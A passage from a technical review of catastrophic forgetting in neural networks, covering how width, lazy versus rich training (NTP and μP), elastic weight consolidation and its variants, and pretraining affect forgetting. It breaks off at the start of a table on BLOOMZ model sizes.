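Mirzadeh and colleagues express the benefit of moving less as a bound. If the weights travel a distance $D$ during a new task, the old loss rises by at most

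$$D\,G$$

where $G$ is the largest gradient of the old loss within that distance. They also point out that wider networks have sparser gradients, which is weaker evidence. Their bound for sparsity counts the entries of the gradient that are not zero, while their histograms show a larger share of small entries. Many small entries can still add up to a large change.

### Guha and Lakshman's bound

Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, turned the idea that wide networks move less into a bound on forgetting. They assume that when a layer with $W$ active units trains on a new task, its weights change, relative to their size before the task, by at most

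$$\gamma W^{-\beta}$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that depend on the data. They don't prove this assumption, but they measured the change at many widths and fitted the constants. On Rotated MNIST $\beta$ was 0.311, and on a rotated version of Fashion-MNIST it was 0.12.

They then follow the changes through the layers. For an input from task $t$, the expected difference between the network's output just after that task and its output after a later task $t'$ is at most on the order of

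$$(t'-t)\;L\,2^{L}\;\bar\lambda\,\chi\;\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L}s_l\lVert A_l\rVert\Big)\;\gamma\,W^{-\beta}\,\alpha^{(1-2\beta)/2}$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $t'-t$ is the number of tasks learned since, so the bound grows in proportion to it.
- $L$ is the number of layers. $L\,2^L$ is 8 for two layers and 64 for four.
- $\chi$ is the length of the longest input vector in the task.
- $\lVert A_l\rVert$ is the most that layer $l$'s weights can stretch a vector, and $s_l$ is the steepest slope of its activation function.
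- $\bar\lambda$ compares the sizes of the weights that different tasks use.
- $\alpha$ is the share of units that each task uses, chosen at random. It is 1 in an ordinary network.

The factor $W^{-\beta}$ describes the diminishing returns from added width. Halving the factor takes a network about nine times as wide when $\beta$ is 0.311, and more than 300 times as wide when $\beta$ is 0.12.

The bound has a weakness as an explanation of forgetting, because it depends on an input's length but not on which task the input came from. If the tasks share every layer, it also limits how much the network's outputs on the new task can change, so a value small enough to rule out forgetting would also rule out learning. The theory avoids this by giving each task its own input and output layers, which the experiments did not do. The stretching factors $\lVert A_l\rVert$ can also grow with width, as Guha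 and Lakshman acknowledge, so the whole bound may shrink more slowly than $W^{-\beta}$.

The experiments tested networks with one hidden layer, up to 65,536 units wide, using five rotations of each dataset and five passes through each task's data.

| Hidden units | Rotated MNIST, learning accuracy | Rotated MNIST, forgetting | Rotated Fashion-MNIST, learning accuracy | Rotated Fashion-MNIST, forgetting |
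|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 93.0% | 37.7 | 82.1% | 46.0 |
| 2,048 | 94.3% | 31.2 | 83.3% | 44.8 |
| 32,768 | 95.6% | 26.6 | 84.9% | 44.3 |
| 65,536 | 95.6% | 26.7 | 85.5% | 44.6 |

In Guha and Lakshman's Rotated MNIST results, each doubling of width reduced forgetting by about one point, both below 2,048 units and from there to 32,768. Only the last doubling had no effect. This doesn't match their statement that forgetting changes much less beyond about 2,000 units, though the benefit per added unit did shrink, since each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before. On Fashion-MNIST, width made little difference at any size.

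Rotated images of house numbers were an exception. Width hardly affected forgetting in networks with one hidden layer and increased it in those with two or three. A residual network 20 times the standard width forgot 40.1 points on the same images, against 43.8 at standard width. But its learning accuracy was also lower, at 90.7% instead of 92.6%, so it had less accuracy to lose.

The term for $\alpha$ also greatly underestimates the effect it describes. In a network with 16,384 hidden units, letting each task use a random tenth of them cut forgetting on Rotated MNIST from 27.9 points to 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.311, the same change lowers the bound by only about a third. Two tasks share just 1% of the units, so the network works much like methods that reserve units for each task.

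### Longer training removes the benefit

In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) questioned whether realistic networks are wide enough to be lazy. Theoretical guarantees often require width to grow as a high power of depth, or even exponentially with it. Wenger and colleagues trained a two-layer network on Rotated MNIST, and ten-layer wide residual networks on tasks from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

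As the two-layer network got wider, forgetting fell steadily and the relative change in its weights approached zero, as the theory predicts. In the residual networks, width reduced forgetting only when training on each task was short. When Wenger and colleagues trained them to convergence, forgetting no longer fell with width. The networks' weights still changed a good deal, even at widths beyond those used in practice.

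Wenger and colleagues attribute most of the apparent benefit of width in short training to lower learning accuracy, because a network that never learned a task well has less accuracy to lose. That may explain their own results, but it can't explain those of Mirzadeh and colleagues, whose wider networks learned the tasks better and still forgot less. Those networks were trained for only five passes through each task's data, however, so the benefit might have disappeared with longer training.

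### Controlling how much features change

In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation for the conflicting results. Width and laziness usually increase together, so the researchers separated them by changing how the network's outputs and learning rate scale with width.

They compared two such schemes, called parameterisations. In the neural tangent parameterisation (NTP), which matches the default in the software library PyTorch, features change less as the network gets wider. In the maximal update parameterisation (μP), the amount of change stays the same at every width. For a network of width $N$, the schemes differ as follows:

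| | NTP | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Extra division of the output | none | by $\gamma_0\sqrt N$ |
| Learning rate multiplied by | 1 | $\gamma_0^2 N$ |
| Factor that scales feature changes | $1/\sqrt N$ | $\gamma_0$ |

Dividing the output by a larger number forces the hidden features to change more to produce the same change in output, and the higher learning rate lets them do so. $\gamma_0$ therefore sets the amount of feature learning. Training becomes fully lazy as $\gamma_0$ approaches 0 and is rich at $\gamma_0 = 1$.

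Graldi and colleagues adjusted the formulas so that both schemes are identical at a width of 64 with $\gamma_0 = 1$. With this adjustment, an NTP network of width $N$ is the same as a μP network with

$$\gamma_0=\sqrt{\frac{64}{N}}$$

Widening an NTP network from 64 to 4,096 channels is therefore equivalent to widening a μP network by the same amount and also lowering $\gamma_0$ from 1 to 0.125. Widening a network with PyTorch's default settings changes both its size and its laziness.

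The main experiments used a residual network and Split CIFAR-10, which has five tasks of two classes, with a separate output head for each task. To allow for differences in learning accuracy, they measured forgetting as a share of each task's peak accuracy. A fall from 100% to 80% counts as 20% forgetting, and a fall from 40% to 30% counts as 25%, although it is half as many percentage points.

Wider networks forgot less under NTP but not under μP with $\gamma_0 = 1$, where the curves for the wider networks almost coincided. Widening added just as many parameters under μP, so extra parameters alone did not reduce forgetting on these tasks.

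Graldi and colleagues found the same contrast in fully connected networks trained on two Permuted MNIST tasks. They used only 30 training images, which made it possible to also calculate how an infinitely wide network would behave. As the networks got wider, their forgetting approached the limit calculated for each parameterisation.

Next they varied $\gamma_0$ in networks of several widths. When $\gamma_0$ was small, the features changed little and the networks forgot little. Above a threshold, both feature change and forgetting rose sharply. Very lazy networks, however, learned new tasks poorly. On Split CIFAR-10, average accuracy was highest when $\gamma_0$ was about 0.1. Up to that value, more feature learning improved accuracy on new tasks and caused little forgetting. Above it, the gains in learning got smaller and forgetting grew quickly.

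The best value was about the same at every width, so an experimenter could find it in a small network and use it in a large one. It was also about 0.1 on Permuted MNIST. Above the best value, widening the network further did not improve average accuracy. In joint training on CIFAR-10, by contrast, more width and more feature learning always helped.

Training length fits the same explanation. Graldi and colleagues found that training NTP networks for longer changed their features more, increased forgetting and reduced the benefit of width. The five passes used by Mirzadeh and colleagues would have kept wide networks fairly lazy, while training to convergence, as Wenger and colleagues did, would have made them richer. Extra depth also increases feature change under both parameterisations, which may partly explain why deeper networks forgot more. In preliminary tests with a version of μP that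 corrects for depth, networks of every depth forgot about the same amount.

Across widths and values of $\gamma_0$, networks whose features changed more also forgot more. The correlation was strong, but the experiment did not fully isolate feature change, because the learning rate rises with the square of $\gamma_0$. Graldi and colleagues suggest that the learning rate becomes too high at large values of $\gamma_0$, which could explain why the threshold is sharp.

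The best amount of feature learning also depends on the tasks. When Graldi and colleagues shuffled fewer pixels in Permuted MNIST, making the tasks more alike, the best $\gamma_0$ moved towards 1. On Tiny ImageNet, split into five tasks of 40 classes each, the best value was 1, and forgetting fell again once $\gamma_0$ was high enough. The network seems to have learned features from the first task that it could reuse for later ones, so those features changed little afterwards.

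Even at high values of $\gamma_0$, wider networks forgot less on these 40-class tasks, but not when each task had two classes. A network can therefore benefit from width after rich training on its first task if later tasks don't require much further change.

### How training length and width trade off

A theory of gradient descent gives another reason why widening a network has limited benefits. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, analysed a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units that square their inputs. In each task, every class consists of two clusters of points on opposite sides of the origin, so a linear model can't separate the classes. Clusters from different tasks lie in perpendicular directions.

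After $K$ tasks, with $T$ training steps per task and a learning rate of $\eta$, the training loss on task $k$ has changed by at most about

$$\frac{\eta T\sqrt{K-k}}{d}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{d\,p(d)}\right)+\frac{(\eta TK)^2}{\sqrt m}$$

ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $n$ is the number of examples in each later task, and $p(d)$ is a power of the logarithm of $d$.

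Width appears only in the last term. Quadrupling the width halves that term but leaves the first unchanged, so width alone can't bring the bound to zero. Doubling the number of training steps quadruples the last term, and offsetting this would take a network 16 times as wide. This agrees with the finding that longer training can cancel the benefit of width.

The first term shrinks when later tasks have more examples, because random variation in their data then causes less interference. Consistent with this, Taheri and colleagues found on Split MNIST that giving later tasks more examples generally reduced forgetting of the first task. In the single-pass experiments described in the first section, more data per task increased forgetting, but it also meant more weight updates, whereas Taheri and colleagues count training steps and examples separately.

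In the paper's experiments with three cluster tasks, increasing the width from 100 to 1,000 units reduced forgetting, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference. The paper's theorem requires a far greater width, on the order of $d^8K^4$. With ten input dimensions and three tasks, that is about eight billion units before constants and logarithms. The theory also covers only lazy training, so it doesn't apply to rich networks.

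### Forgetting that rises and then falls

Most of these experiments began with networks that could already learn each task well. With much smaller networks, adding parameters might at first make forgetting worse. In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer to fit a sine curve through 40 noisy points. As they added hidden units, forgetting rose until the number of parameters was close to what the task required, and then fell.

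Sanati and colleagues measured forgetting by copying a network, training each copy on targets drawn from its own predictions, and comparing the copies' combined predictions with the original network's. These targets contain no new information, so the researchers counted any change in the predictions as forgetting.

This experiment had only one task, so it doesn't show that a sequence of tasks would produce the same peak. But it is a reason to be cautious about extending the results for wide networks to very small ones. The narrowest networks tested by Mirzadeh and colleagues and by Guha and Lakshman learned each Rotated MNIST task to more than 90% accuracy, so they may already have been past any such peak.

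### Separating room from feature change

The μP experiments come closest so far to a direct test. On Split CIFAR-10, widening rich networks did not reduce forgetting, but lowering $\gamma_0$ did, without adding parameters. For short task sequences like this one, smaller changes to features explain the benefit of width better than extra capacity does.

Width still had some effect of its own. When Graldi and colleagues held $\gamma_0$ fixed below the threshold, wider networks forgot less. The random example above suggests that this is because accidental overlap between tasks shrinks as the number of units grows. Having more directions helps even though the narrower network could already represent the tasks.

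Five tasks of two classes each can't show what happens when a network is close to its capacity. A better test would be to train μP networks of several widths at the same $\gamma_0$, check that their features change by the same amount, and keep adding tasks until joint training fails in the narrowest network. Each network would need to train on each task until it reached a set accuracy, because a fixed number of passes could leave some networks undertrained.

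If spare capacity matters near the limit of how many tasks a network can learn in joint training, the narrow networks should start to forget more than the wide ones as they approach their limits. If only feature change matters, forgetting should stay similar at every width until the narrow networks can no longer learn all the tasks even in joint training.

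## Whether regularisation can replace capacity

Regularisation methods keep a network's size fixed and let every task train all the weights. While the network learns a new task, they penalise changes to the weights or outputs that earlier tasks rely on. A penalty can't make a network represent more than its size allows, so regularisation can't raise the joint ceiling. At best, it raises the sequential ceiling towards the joint one. The best-known regularisation method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC).

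### How elastic weight consolidation works

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived EWC from Bayes' rule. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $D_A$ and $D_B$ for the data of two tasks, then

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)-\log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is minus the ordinary training loss on task B, and the last doesn't depend on the weights. Everything that matters about task A is therefore in the middle term, which measures how plausible each setting of the weights is in light of task A's data. Computing this term exactly isn't feasible for a neural network. EWC approximates it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on the weight's value after task A, $\theta^*_{A,i}$. The logarithm of a bell curve is a negative square, so the loss for task B becomes

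$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The Fisher information of a weight is large if a small change to the weight would greatly change the network's label probabilities. Near a minimum, it is equivalent to the second derivative of the loss, so EWC's penalty estimates how much the loss on the old task would rise. For linear models, that rise is $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}\Sigma_A\Delta$, as given in the section on interference. EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, because the full matrix would have 3.8 billion entries even for LeNet-5.

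*Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (2026) connects the penalty to the effect of a single training step. Close to the old solution, the penalty's gradient is roughly $\lambda$ times the gradient of the old loss, $g_1$. A step of size $\eta$ then changes the old loss by about

$$-\eta\,(g_1\cdot g_2+\lambda\lVert g_1\rVert^2)$$

The added term lowers the loss on task A, much as if part of each step trained on that task again. This is guaranteed only when the steps are small and stay near the old solution, and the diagonal captures the whole matrix.

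For longer sequences, EWC adds up the penalties. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a replication with the same title as the original, write the loss for task $T$ as

$$L(\theta)=L_T(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_i F_{t,i}\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{t,i})^2$$

A sum of quadratic penalties is also a quadratic penalty, so two extra numbers per weight are enough to store the penalties for any number of tasks. Training with EWC therefore takes three times the storage of the weights alone.

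*On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) points out that using a separate penalty for each earlier task counts early tasks more than once, because the solution for task B already reflects the penalty for task A. Suppose a model has one weight, its best value is 0 for task A and 1 for tasks B and C, and all three tasks are equally important. After task B, the weight is 0.5. Separate penalties centred on 0 and 0.5 keep it at 0.5 after task C, although the best compromise is ⅔. A single penalty centred on the latest value, with the importances added together, gives ⅔.

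### One weight and many weights

A one-weight model also shows how protection can turn into an inability to learn. Let the best value of the weight be 0 for all $T-1$ earlier tasks and 1 for the new one. Each task's loss is half the squared distance from its best value, so every importance is 1, and $\lambda$ is 1 too. Training then minimises

$$\tfrac12(w-1)^2+\tfrac{T-1}{2}\,w^2$$

which gives $w=1/T$. The weight moves half of the way for the second task, a tenth of the way for the tenth, and a hundredth of the way for the hundredth. By then the old tasks are almost perfect and the new one is almost unlearned.

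Weakening the penalty only moves the error to the old tasks. Joint training doesn't help either, since it also gives $1/T$, the value that minimises the total loss on all $T$ tasks. EWC therefore already reaches the lowest total loss possible here, and only more parameters or a signal identifying the task could reduce it further.

With many weights, the outcome depends on which ones the tasks use. If a weight has importance $f$ for the new task and a total importance of $S$ for the old ones, and other weights don't affect the result, it moves a share

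$$\frac{f}{f+\lambda S}$$

of the way to its new best value. A weight that no earlier task needed moves all the way. If a model has 100 weights and each task depends on a different one, it can learn 100 tasks perfectly, and trouble starts with the 101st.

The penalty can also make a new task rely on weights that the old task does not need. For example, suppose a linear model has two weights, and an old task requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0). Training on this task gives the weights (1, 0), and only the first weight has any importance. A new task then requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 1). Ordinary training changes both weights equally and ends at (0.5, −0.5), which halves the output for the old task. Training with EWC leads to (1, −1), which solves both tasks.

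EWC does worse on the two-weight model from the first section. After task A, the weights are at (0.5, 0.5) and both have an importance of 1. With $\lambda$ at 1, training on task B ends at (0.75, 0.5), where the outputs are 1.25 for task A and 0.75 for task B instead of 1 for both. Changing $\lambda$ only shifts error between the tasks, because the two errors always add up to 0.5. With the full Fisher matrix, EWC would reach (1, 0), which solves both tasks, because moving there doesn't change the output for task A. EWC uses only the matrix's diagonal, which penalises this move even though it is harmless. A better measure of importance would therefore let the model learn both tasks without a third weight.

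### Results on digits and Atari games

In tests on three Permuted MNIST tasks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that EWC kept accuracy high on old tasks while the network learned new ones. An equal penalty on every weight reduced forgetting but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) also found that equal penalties worked significantly worse than penalties scaled by the Fisher information or by a substitute that needs less computation, taken from the squared gradients that some optimisers already store.

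With EWC, error grew only modestly over a longer sequence of tasks. However, Kirkpatrick and colleagues searched over network widths from 400 to 2,000 units in each of two hidden layers and reported the best result. These networks have between about 0.5 million and 5.6 million weights, compared with about 60,000 in LeNet-5. The experiment therefore doesn't show that EWC can make up for a small network. Their reason for expecting EWC to work also assumes spare capacity. They argue that a network with more weights than it needs probably has a solution to the new task close to its solution to the old one.

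Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher information of pairs of tasks to see whether a network with six hidden layers used different weights for each. When two tasks differed only in a small square of shuffled pixels, the network used similar weights for both throughout its layers. When nearly the whole image was shuffled, it used different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output.

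The replication gave weaker results. Loke and colleagues found that over ten Permuted MNIST tasks, EWC clearly improved accuracy only on the first task, partly because their network forgot little without it. EWC helped more on ten rotations of MNIST, where it improved overall accuracy too. They also tried the original early-stopping rule, which checks accuracy on all the tasks so far. It stopped training on most tasks after about two passes through the data, because accuracy on old tasks was falling and not because the network was overfitting. Stopping this early limits forgetting by itself, which makes it harder to tell how much EWC's penalty contributes.

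Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained a network to play ten Atari games, returning to each several times. A score of 10 meant playing every game at least as well as a human. The score stayed below 1 without EWC. With EWC, the network learned several games but didn't match ten separately trained networks. The network had about four times as many parameters as the standard one for these games, plus a few reserved for each game. Giving the network the identity of the current game improved the score only modestly.

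To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on one game and added noise to its weights. Noise that mostly avoided the weights with high Fisher information did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher information identifies important weights. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher information, did as much harm as the noise that mostly avoided important weights. They concluded that EWC underestimated the importance of some weights, and that this was probably its chief limitation. A larger network wouldn't necessarily correct those estimates.

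### Errors in measuring importance

EWC can protect a task less when the network has learned it better. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, show this for the output layer. The importance of the weights leading to class $k$ is the average of

$$(p_k-y_k)^2\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w_k}\right)^2$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the class, $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $z_k$ is the logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, the first factor is 0.16. At 0.99 it is 0.0001, or 1,600 times smaller.

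Calculating importance from the gradients of the training loss causes a related problem. In the two-weight model, these gradients are exactly zero after task A, so neither weight would be protected, although the output depends on both. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that when importance was calculated after training had converged, the penalty was only about a ten-thousandth of the loss on the data and had no effect. The researchers instead calculated it at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still large.

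Memory aware synapses (MAS) avoids vanishing gradients by measuring how much each weight affects the size of the outputs. Liu and Chang show that MAS can protect the wrong weights. It assigns high importance to weights that affect a large negative logit, although changing that logit would hardly affect the probabilities. Protecting these weights unnecessarily leaves fewer for a new task.

To fix this, they reverse the sign of every logit when calculating importance, so that a confident correct prediction counts as a large error. They report that this clearly outperforms EWC, MAS and other variants on image classification and on training a model to follow instructions about images. But their formula doesn't fully remove the unnecessary protection. With logits of 4 for the correct class and 0 and −6 for two others, the first factor in the importance is about 1 for the correct class but also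 0.995 for the class at −6, whose score becomes the highest when the signs are reversed.

### Eight products in a factory

Maschler, Pham and Weyrich (2021), in *Regularization-based Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Discrete Manufacturing*, tested EWC and online EWC on data from a hydraulic press with eight pumps. Online EWC keeps one combined importance for all earlier tasks instead of a separate one for each. A recurrent network with two hidden layers of 200 units had to recognise abnormal pump behaviour from pressure readings, and each task was a different product. The results are averages over 20 random sequences of products.

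| Method | Final average, five tasks | Final average, eight tasks | Accuracy on each new task, eight-task run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66% | 61% | 90–92% |
| EWC | 77% | 73% | 85–91%, no clear trend |
| Online EWC | 82% | 75% | fell from 90% to 68% |

Maschler and colleagues concluded that online EWC had used up its "regularization capacity" after eight tasks. The decline in its accuracy on new tasks resembles the behaviour of the one-weight model but doesn't show that the network was full, because ordinary EWC still learned new tasks to at least 85% accuracy on the same network.

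An excessive penalty could also explain the result. Maschler and colleagues list a value of 10 for a parameter $\gamma$, which they don't define. In online EWC, $\gamma$ usually multiplies the old importances after each task and is at most 1, so that older tasks count for less. If it has that role here, the first task's importances would have been multiplied by a million before the eighth task began, which would stop learning in a network of almost any size. They didn't report results from joint training or a larger network, either of which would have helped to distinguish an excessive penalty from a lack of capacity.

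### Forgetting on purpose

If protection for old tasks keeps building up, one remedy is to let some of it expire. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, gave each weight a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how uncertain the weight is. Their method, MESU, updates the mean by

$$\Delta\mu=-\sigma^2\frac{\partial C}{\partial\mu}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}(\mu_{\text{prior}}-\mu)$$

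where $C$ is the expected loss. In the first term, $\sigma^2$ acts as a learning rate, so uncertain weights change quickly and well-established ones slowly. The second term pulls the weight back towards its starting assumption, $\mu_{\text{prior}}$, which erases old information. $N$ is the memory window, which sets how much recent data the network should retain.

Without deliberate forgetting, $\sigma^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates, much as the weight in the one-weight model moves only $1/T$ of the way. With a finite window it levels off at

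$$\frac{1}{NH+1/\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}$$

where $H$ is the second derivative of the loss, which plays the same role as EWC's importance. Each weight therefore keeps some ability to change, however long the sequence.

Bonnet and colleagues trained networks with only 50 hidden units on 200 Permuted MNIST tasks, with a memory window of five tasks. After the final task, MESU averaged 91.3% accuracy on the last five tasks, compared with 88.5% for online EWC and 87.0% for synaptic intelligence. FOO-VB Diagonal, a Bayesian method without deliberate forgetting, gradually lost its ability to learn and fell below 70% on recent tasks.

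FOO-VB Diagonal had a higher average than MESU over all 200 tasks. MESU kept the network able to learn by deliberately forgetting older tasks, so it didn't raise the number of tasks the network held at once. It suits a stream of data in which old tasks become less relevant, but is a poor choice if all of them still matter.

Bonnet and colleagues also found that the best window depended on the network's width. Narrow networks performed best on the last five tasks with a window of about five, while wider ones benefited from windows of 20 or more. Regularisation therefore worked better with more capacity, provided that the window also increased.

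### Adding units when the penalty leaves too little room

Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026) kept the EWC penalty in *NORACL* and let the network grow. They argue that regularising a fixed network only works if its size already suits the number of future tasks and how much those tasks have in common. Their method starts with a small network and monitors two signals during training. One is the share of a layer's units that give independent patterns of activity. The other is the Fisher information of the layer's weights on the current task, compared with its past level.

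When both signals are high enough, the method adds units to that layer. The new units' outgoing weights start at zero, so adding them doesn't change the network's outputs. Their importance is also zero, so the penalty doesn't restrict how they change during training. The expanded networks matched or exceeded the final accuracy of fixed networks sized for the whole sequence, with 10–20% fewer parameters. The method added units mostly to early layers for dissimilar tasks, and nearer the output for similar ones.

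This supports adding parameters when tasks have little in common, but the trigger isn't a direct test of saturation. High Fisher information on the current task means that the task is sensitive to the weights, whether or not old tasks need them. It can also be high just because the network hasn't learned the new task yet and its errors are large. Raghunathan and colleagues require both signals partly to avoid growing the network because of temporary fluctuations.

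### Effective model capacity

A much broader claim is that any network's ability to represent new tasks declines as tasks diverge, whatever the architecture or training method. Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025), in *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning*, base it on a new definition of capacity. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the lowest combined loss that training can reach on tasks 1 to $i$. For a sequence of $K$ tasks, the effective capacity at task $k$ is

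$$\epsilon_k^*=\sum_{i=k}^{K}\max(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_i)$$

This quantity is a loss, so a higher value means that the network represents the tasks less well. It changes from one task to the next according to the difference equation

$$\epsilon_{k+1}^*-\epsilon_k^*=\min_{\mathbf{k}}\,\max_{\mathbf{T}}\left\{\langle\partial_wV,dw\rangle+\sum_T\langle\partial_TV,dT\rangle\right\}$$

Here $V$ is the lowest total loss over the rest of the sequence, $dw$ is the change in the weights and $dT$ is the change in a task's data. The minimum and maximum run over the tasks so far and their possible datasets. The equation expresses the reasonable idea that a shift in the data forces the weights to change and that both changes affect the loss on all the tasks.

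From this, Chakraborty and Raghavan derive a lower bound that grows without limit as tasks are added, even if each differs only slightly from the last. The derivation contains a sign error. They show that $\epsilon_{k+1}^*-\epsilon_k^*$ is at most some positive quantity $X$. Multiplying by −1 gives that $\epsilon_k^*-\epsilon_{k+1}^*$ is at least $-X$, but they write $X$. The theorem also assumes that the gradient of the loss stays above a fixed positive value at the best weights, but the gradient is zero at an ordinary minimum.

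Another problem with the definition is that $\epsilon_k^*$ adds up losses over all the remaining tasks, so it can grow without limit as the number of tasks increases, even if the network never gets any worse. If the largest loss stays at 0.1 throughout, the effective capacity at the start is 1 for ten tasks and 100 for a thousand.

The experiments, none of which used EWC, support a narrower conclusion. In one, a small network learned 20 sine waves, each with a slightly larger amplitude and frequency than the last, while also retraining on earlier ones. Larger shifts between tasks led to larger losses, and a simple penalty on the weights slowed the rise but didn't stop it when the shifts were large. In another, a convolutional network learned ten classes of handwritten characters. Learning stayed stable, though later classes needed larger weight changes.

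Chakraborty and Raghavan also trained language models with 8 million and 134 million parameters on encyclopedia articles, computer code, scientific papers and books, in that order. Loss on separate web text generally rose during training, even when 20% of the data came from earlier sources. The larger model had lower losses throughout. The smaller model had a lower loss on the web text when trained on all four sources together than when trained on them in sequence. Its size was the same in both cases, so the difference points to interference more than to a shortage of capacity. Web text wasn't one of the tasks, so some of the rise may reflect only how much the latest source differed from web pages.

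### Why a larger network can need a stronger penalty

EWC did worse in De Lange and colleagues' larger networks (see the section on depth), which suggests that a lack of capacity was not its main problem. In the wide network, the cause was forgetting rather than poor learning, so the penalty was failing to protect the old tasks.

The diagonal approximation offers a possible reason. Suppose $N$ weights all receive the same input of 1, and the output is their sum divided by $\sqrt N$. To change the output by $\delta$, training changes each weight by $\delta/\sqrt N$. With squared error, the old loss rises by $\delta^2/2$. But each weight has an importance of only $1/N$, so the penalty is

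$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot N\cdot\frac1N\cdot\frac{\delta^2}{N}=\frac{\lambda\delta^2}{2N}$$

With ten times as many weights, the penalty for the same damage is a tenth as large. This is an extreme case because all the weights do the same thing. When each task depends on its own weights, the diagonal approximation is accurate and the problem disappears. Real networks probably fall between these two cases.

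De Lange and colleagues' tuning rule starts with a strong penalty and weakens it until the network learns the new task well enough. If the starting strength is the same for every network, the rule can't correct a starting penalty that is too weak for a wide network, because it only weakens the penalty. Their results therefore count against using EWC with the same tuning at every size, but they don't show that EWC can't benefit from extra parameters.

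### Choosing between the remedies

When a network with EWC performs poorly, four measurements can help to show what to change.

| Measurement | Result | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | Too low, even on the training data | More parameters, or a task signal if the tasks conflict |
| Accuracy on old and new tasks as $\lambda$ rises | Old tasks improve and new ones stay accurate | A stronger penalty |
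| Accuracy on old tasks after adding noise to weights that EWC rates as unimportant | Falls sharply | A better importance estimate |
| Accuracy of a copy of the network that learns the new task with old data mixed in | High on all tasks, although no value of $\lambda$ achieves this | A better importance estimate |

The copy in the last row should start from the network's weights before the new task. Training it can reveal a fault that the noise test misses, because EWC can also assign high importance to harmless changes. In the two-weight model, for example, EWC assigns high importance to both weights, so there is nowhere to add noise, but a copy trained on both tasks would succeed.

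If the copy also fails, more parameters are a reasonable next step, though the cause could also be a poor learning rate or too little training. Low accuracy only on new test images suggests overfitting, which extra parameters might not fix. Any comparison between network sizes also needs a new search for $\lambda$ at each size, over both higher and lower values, since a larger network may do worse only because its penalty is too weak.

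## Whether larger pretrained models forget less

Most of the networks discussed so far started from random weights. Developers usually train large models at length on broad data (pretraining), then fine-tune them on narrower data. The earlier task is then everything the model learned in pretraining, and the model starts each new task with features that may already suit it.

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer reported in 2022 that pretrained models forget less as they get larger. According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), they suggested that larger models' hidden representations are closer to perpendicular, which would reduce interference. In networks trained from scratch, extra width helped mainly when training was lazy, and extra depth often made forgetting worse. Later studies of language models disagree about whether size helps, partly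 because they differ in how they measure forgetting and how much they train the models.

### What pretraining changes

*An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) found that pretrained models forgot much less than the same models trained from random weights. A pretrained ResNet-18 lost only about seven points on tasks made from 50 classes of CIFAR photographs, but it forgot more when the tasks were diverse. Larger language models and those pretrained on more varied text forgot less over sequences of 5 and 15 diverse tasks.

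One proposed reason that pretrained models forget less is that pretraining leaves the weights in a flatter region of the loss. If the curvature is a tenth as large, the same weight change raises the loss on earlier tasks by about a tenth as much, whatever the size of the model.

This advantage may fade over a long sequence of tasks. *Transfer without Forgetting* (2022) tracked a pretrained ResNet-18 as it learned tasks from CIFAR-100 while retraining on stored examples. With each task, the network's later layers drifted further from their pretrained state and their features became less useful for the pretraining data, so only the first new task got the full benefit of pretraining.

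Forgetting also depends on the kind of new training. *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision* (2022) continued to pretrain BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, on successive batches of scientific abstracts. This training was self-supervised, meaning that the correct answers came from the text itself. The models showed almost no forgetting on a control dataset.

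### When the larger model has more to lose

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that forgetting rose with model size. They fine-tuned four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model, on five writing tasks in a fixed order, starting with text simplification and ending with headlines. After each task, they tested abilities the model had before fine-tuning. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop from the original score, averaged over the five rounds of testing.

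| BLOOMZ parameters | Domain knowledge, before and after | Forgetting | Reading comprehension, before and after | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
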